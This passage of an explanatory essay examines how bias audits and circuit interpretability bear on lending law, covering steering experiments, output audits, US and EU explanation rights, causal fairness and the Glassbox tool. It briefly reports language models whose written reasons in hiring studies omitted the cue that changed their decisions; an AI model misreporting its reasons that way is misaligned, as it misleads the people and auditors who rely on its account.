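The results on court cases are harder to reconcile. The only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream White English. For Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, the dialect changed conviction rates by about 3 points. Steering towards the Black end of the race direction gave a score of almost 20, or about 5 with a direction built from other texts. When the prompt instead stated the defendant's race, the model convicted Black defendants nearly 15 points less often than White ones. The other three models also convicted Black defendants less often when the prompt stated their race and more often under steering. A positive steering score therefore cannot be used to predict what a model will do when the prompt states a defendant's race. Cyberey and colleagues note that the models often associated sentences with a different group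 from the one in the labels, which could explain why the methods disagree.

### The case for testing outputs alone

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, define a model as biased if its response to the same financial information changes with the applicant's social group, whatever the mechanism. They gave five open models 197 simulated mortgage applications, stating the applicant's race as Black or White. Every model offered Black applicants a higher interest rate on average, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and the rates differed for 17 to 42% of the applications. This test required no steering. They later used steering to reduce the gaps by about a third on average, but they appear to have chosen the strength that worked best on those same applications.

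The definition suits applicants because only the decision matters to them. Output audits also work on commercial models whose internals are secret, and they avoid a false alarm that steering can cause. A model may need to represent race for other tasks, and steering that representation strongly enough may change the model's decisions even if race normally has no effect on them.

Output audits cover only the prompts an auditor tries, and steering can help the auditor decide what else to test. In the credit-scoring experiment, steering indicated a gap, and tests using paired applications with suitable names then confirmed it. If steering finds a bias that no realistic application reproduces, the auditor has evidence of a possible weakness, but not of how the model treats applicants.

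Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could require vendors to show that adding such vectors does not systematically change outcomes. The rule would need to specify the size of the vectors, because a model that treats names alike could fail if they were 40 times the natural difference. If they were the natural size, the test would mostly repeat the paired audit, except where researchers patch individual components to look for routes whose effects cancel out.

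## The reasons owed to a refused credit applicant

Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan application, and the applicant asks why, suspecting that her race played a part. The law gives her a right to an explanation and a separate right not to be refused because of her race. The lender can violate either right without violating the other, for example by giving a false explanation for a lawful decision, so evidence that shows whether it respected one right may not show whether it respected the other.

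### What American lenders must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets the detailed rules. A lender that refuses a complete application has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under a passage that America's Credit Unions quotes in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it is not enough to cite internal standards or a failing credit score.

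In its official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without further explanation.

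For a conventional scorecard, which awards points for each factor, the commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest short become the stated reasons. In this made-up case the two methods disagree:

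| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 20 | 40 | 43 |
| Income | 30 | 35 | 52 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 22 | 24 |

Late payments are the first reason under both methods. The second reason is length of residence under the first method (12 points short) and income under the second (22 points short). Either list would be acceptable, so the lender has to name factors that really counted but doesn't have to find the one correct ranking.

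A language model that reads a whole application awards no points per factor, so neither method works directly. The commentary's rule for decisions that people make by judgement, that the reasons must relate to what the person actually reviewed, doesn't fit a language model well either. A circular from CFPB (2023) came closer to the problem by addressing whether lenders using AI may tick reasons on a sample form that do not accurately identify why they refused. On May 12, 2025, the agency withdrew that circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms, both listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because the commentary's accuracy standard makes no exception for complex models.

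### Europe's two rights to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but the court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that invokes trade secrets has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

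A circuit diagram of attention heads is closer to the detailed description that the court considered inadequate in this ruling than to the comparison it suggested. A lender can produce that comparison by changing the application and running the model again.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers credit scoring of individuals, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right concerns automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when a bank employee makes the final decision with a model's help.

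Under the AI Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission's Digital Omnibus package proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would postpone the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not Article 86 itself, which is in another chapter, so it was unclear when an applicant could first rely on Article 86. The GDPR right does not depend on this timetable.

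### Group outcomes

In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), under which ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The agency argues that the statute lacks the kind of language about effects that courts have relied on in other laws. However, a 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. It has accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage applicant may still have a claim where an applicant for a personal loan does not.

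The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. Fair housing groups and two analytics companies had sued in May but did not ask the court to suspend it. Briefing in that case is scheduled to run until January 12, 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Two other organisations filed a second lawsuit in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

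Where a claim is available, the applicant has to identify a specific practice that produces a significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice is necessary. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) note in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. None of this can be established from one refusal or from a network, because it requires data on many applicants and on what happened to their loans.

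Coots and colleagues audited 79,251 personal loans from an online platform whose model receives neither race nor gender. They compared profits because approval rates alone are hard to interpret when groups can differ in creditworthiness. If a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3 to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers apparently got favourable terms for their risk. The platform withheld its risk score, but a model the researchers trained on the same inputs overestimated women's risk and underestimated that of Black borrowers.

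A paired audit of this platform, or a circuit extracted from its pairs, would have revealed nothing, because the application has no gender field to change. A circuit could still help a claimant, who has to name a specific practice, by showing which factor in a large model drives a disparity. The profit comparison can't directly show that refusing an applicant was a mistake, because it covers only people who received loans, and a refused applicant has no repayments to measure.

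### Race, or a stand-in for it

The most direct evidence of disparate treatment is a paired audit of the applicant's own file. Few lenders use race as a model input, though, so the dispute will often be about a stand-in for race, such as her postcode.

The 2026 rule still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as stand-ins for protected characteristics, but only those "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals", as quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). A circuit may show that the model uses postcode, but it can't show what anyone intended. The lender's emails and design documents are better evidence of that. Lenders also have a reason not to look for such a circuit, because finding one and keeping the model anyway might make intention harder to deny.

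Whether using postcode is fair, as opposed to lawful, is the subject of path-specific fairness. Its starting point is a graph of facts in the world, with arrows for causes. In a lending example, race might affect income, which affects the decision, and race might affect where someone lives, which also affects the decision. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, define the effect along a chosen set of paths $\pi$ as

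$$\mathrm{PSE}(\pi) = P\left(y^+_{a_1|\pi,\; a_0|\bar{\pi}}\right) - P\left(y^+_{a_0}\right)$$

Here $y^+$ is approval, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the two groups, and $\bar{\pi}$ is all the other paths. The first term is the chance of approval if a person's group were set to $a_1$ along the paths in $\pi$ and to $a_0$ along the rest. Suppose the chance is 70% for group $a_0$, 60% if only the income path is switched to $a_1$, and 64% if only the postcode path is. The effects are then −10 and −6 percentage points. Someone who accepts income as a legitimate reason but rejects postcode would object only to the 6-point drop.

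Vig and colleagues used the same kind of mediation formula on GPT-2, but their mediators were neurons and attention heads. A graph of these components is easy to confuse with a fairness graph. In a fairness graph, an arrow from sex to job means that being a woman affects which jobs a person gets. No component of the lender's network corresponds to that arrow, because the job is already filled in when the application arrives. A circuit in the network covers only the last arrows of the fairness graph, from the facts on the form to the decision.

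Researchers also disagree about how to draw the causal graph. Binkyte and colleagues treat a home address as a consequence of the protected attribute and regard its influence on a hiring decision as unjustifiable. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, list zip code among the variables that the attribute does not cause. Any link between race and the decision through zip code then counts as a spurious effect, which Binkyte and colleagues do not consider discrimination. The same zip code circuit in a lending model could therefore be discriminatory under the first graph but not under the second.

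The circuit also can't reveal why the postcode matters. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine loan clerks who set interest rates by the formula $y = \beta_0 - x_1 - z$, where $x_1$ is salary and $z$ is race. Say $z$ is +1 for White applicants and −1 for others, so that at equal salaries the clerks charge non-White applicants 2 points more. A company trains a model on these decisions without telling it anyone's race, but includes $x_2$, which is +1 for wealthy neighbourhoods and −1 for poor ones. If race and neighbourhood have a correlation of $r$, the model learns

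$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 - x_1 - r\,x_2$$

With $r = 0.6$, everyone in a poor neighbourhood pays 1.2 points more than people with the same salary in a wealthy one. The average gap between the races is 0.72 points, which is smaller than the clerks' gap but caused entirely by the clerks' prejudice. A circuit analysis would correctly trace the rate to neighbourhood, but the circuit would look the same if people in poor neighbourhoods really had defaulted more often. Telling these two cases apart requires the training data and the repayment records.

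Grabowicz and colleagues also object that path-specific fairness sets no limit on how much influence may pass through a path once someone has declared it fair, so a lender could use an approved path for redlining, the denial of loans to whole neighbourhoods. They propose removing the influence of race while keeping every other factor at the strength it would have had if race had been included. In the redlining example, neighbourhood would then get no weight. This requires race data during training, which many lenders don't hold.

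### An explanation for one applicant

A statement of reasons has to be true for the person who receives it, which an average faithfulness score can't guarantee. A circuit for late payments and income might reproduce 90% of a lending model's behaviour across 1,000 test applications by reproducing all of it for 900 people and none of it for the other 100, whom the model refused for other reasons. A lender that wrote its notices from this circuit would give those 100 people false reasons.

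The lender would have to measure the circuit's faithfulness on the applicant's own file and report the spread across applicants alongside the average. This still requires a corrupted input to compare the file with. Changing only the name on the file would produce a circuit that leaves out income and debt, so the comparison has to be with an application the model would approve, and the lender must choose which one. As with scorecards, comparing the applicant with someone who was barely approved can give different reasons than comparing her with a typical successful applicant, and nothing inside the network determines which comparison to use.

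Simple reruns can also mislead. If late payments and a listed postcode would each be enough for a refusal, as in the earlier example of the two units, the lender has to change both to see that they mattered. Internal evidence could help, since it might point to a factor that nobody had thought to vary. The model's own written account is a poor substitute, because the models in the hiring studies gave plausible reasons that left out the cue that changed their decision.

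### Circuits as compliance paperwork

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, argue that circuits could serve as evidence for auditors, insurers and certification bodies. In one of their examples, a regulator confirms from a model's traceable circuits that its decision rules comply with anti-discrimination norms. The postcode examples show that a regulator can't confirm this from the circuit alone. Sengupta and colleagues also warn of "explanation theater", persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny and leave auditors falsely confident.

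Ajay Pravin Mahale, a master's student in Germany, built Glassbox, an open-source tool that uses circuit discovery to draft the technical documentation that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The user supplies a prompt and two possible next words. In the credit example, the prompt given to GPT-2 is "The applicant credit score is 620. The loan should be" and the two words are "approved" and "denied". The tool then searches for the attention heads responsible for the model's preference between the words and grades the explanation from A to D. The grade depends on sufficiency (how much of the preference the circuit recovers), comprehensiveness (how much ablating the circuit reduces the preference) and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two).

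On a similar sentence about a score of 620, GPT-2 small gets a B, with a sufficiency of 73%, an F1 of 0.61 and a circuit of 14 heads. Two other small models get a C, with F1 scores of 0.57 and 0.59. Their comprehensiveness works out to about 0.49 and 0.50, which meets the published threshold for a B, so the tool's grades don't follow its own scale. The quick version of sufficiency is an estimate, which for the name task in GPT-2 large is 18%, while the measured value is about 34%.

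The documentation acknowledges most of this, including that the grades rest on a single test prompt, that no EU body has endorsed the thresholds, and that a report is not proof of compliance. But one sample output marks a credit-scoring system "COMPLIANT", and another states that an F1 of 0.73 meets the accuracy threshold in Article 15(1) of the AI Act. That article requires an appropriate level of accuracy and sets no numerical threshold.

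Such a report would establish very little for a refused applicant. At best, it identifies attention heads that influence one model's choice of word after one sentence. The lender would have to run the tool on its own model and her application, and even then "head 9, layer 9" would not count as a reason under Regulation B. The tool can also rank the words in a prompt by importance, which is closer to naming a factor, but it uses gradients and does not test whether changing a word would change the decision. The AI Act documentation is written for regulators rather than applicants.

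Its bias check is closer to what she wants to know and does not require a circuit. The check swaps "male applicant" and "female applicant" in a sentence about a loan and compares the probabilities of the answer. In the sample output, the gap is 12 percentage points, and the tool does not flag it.
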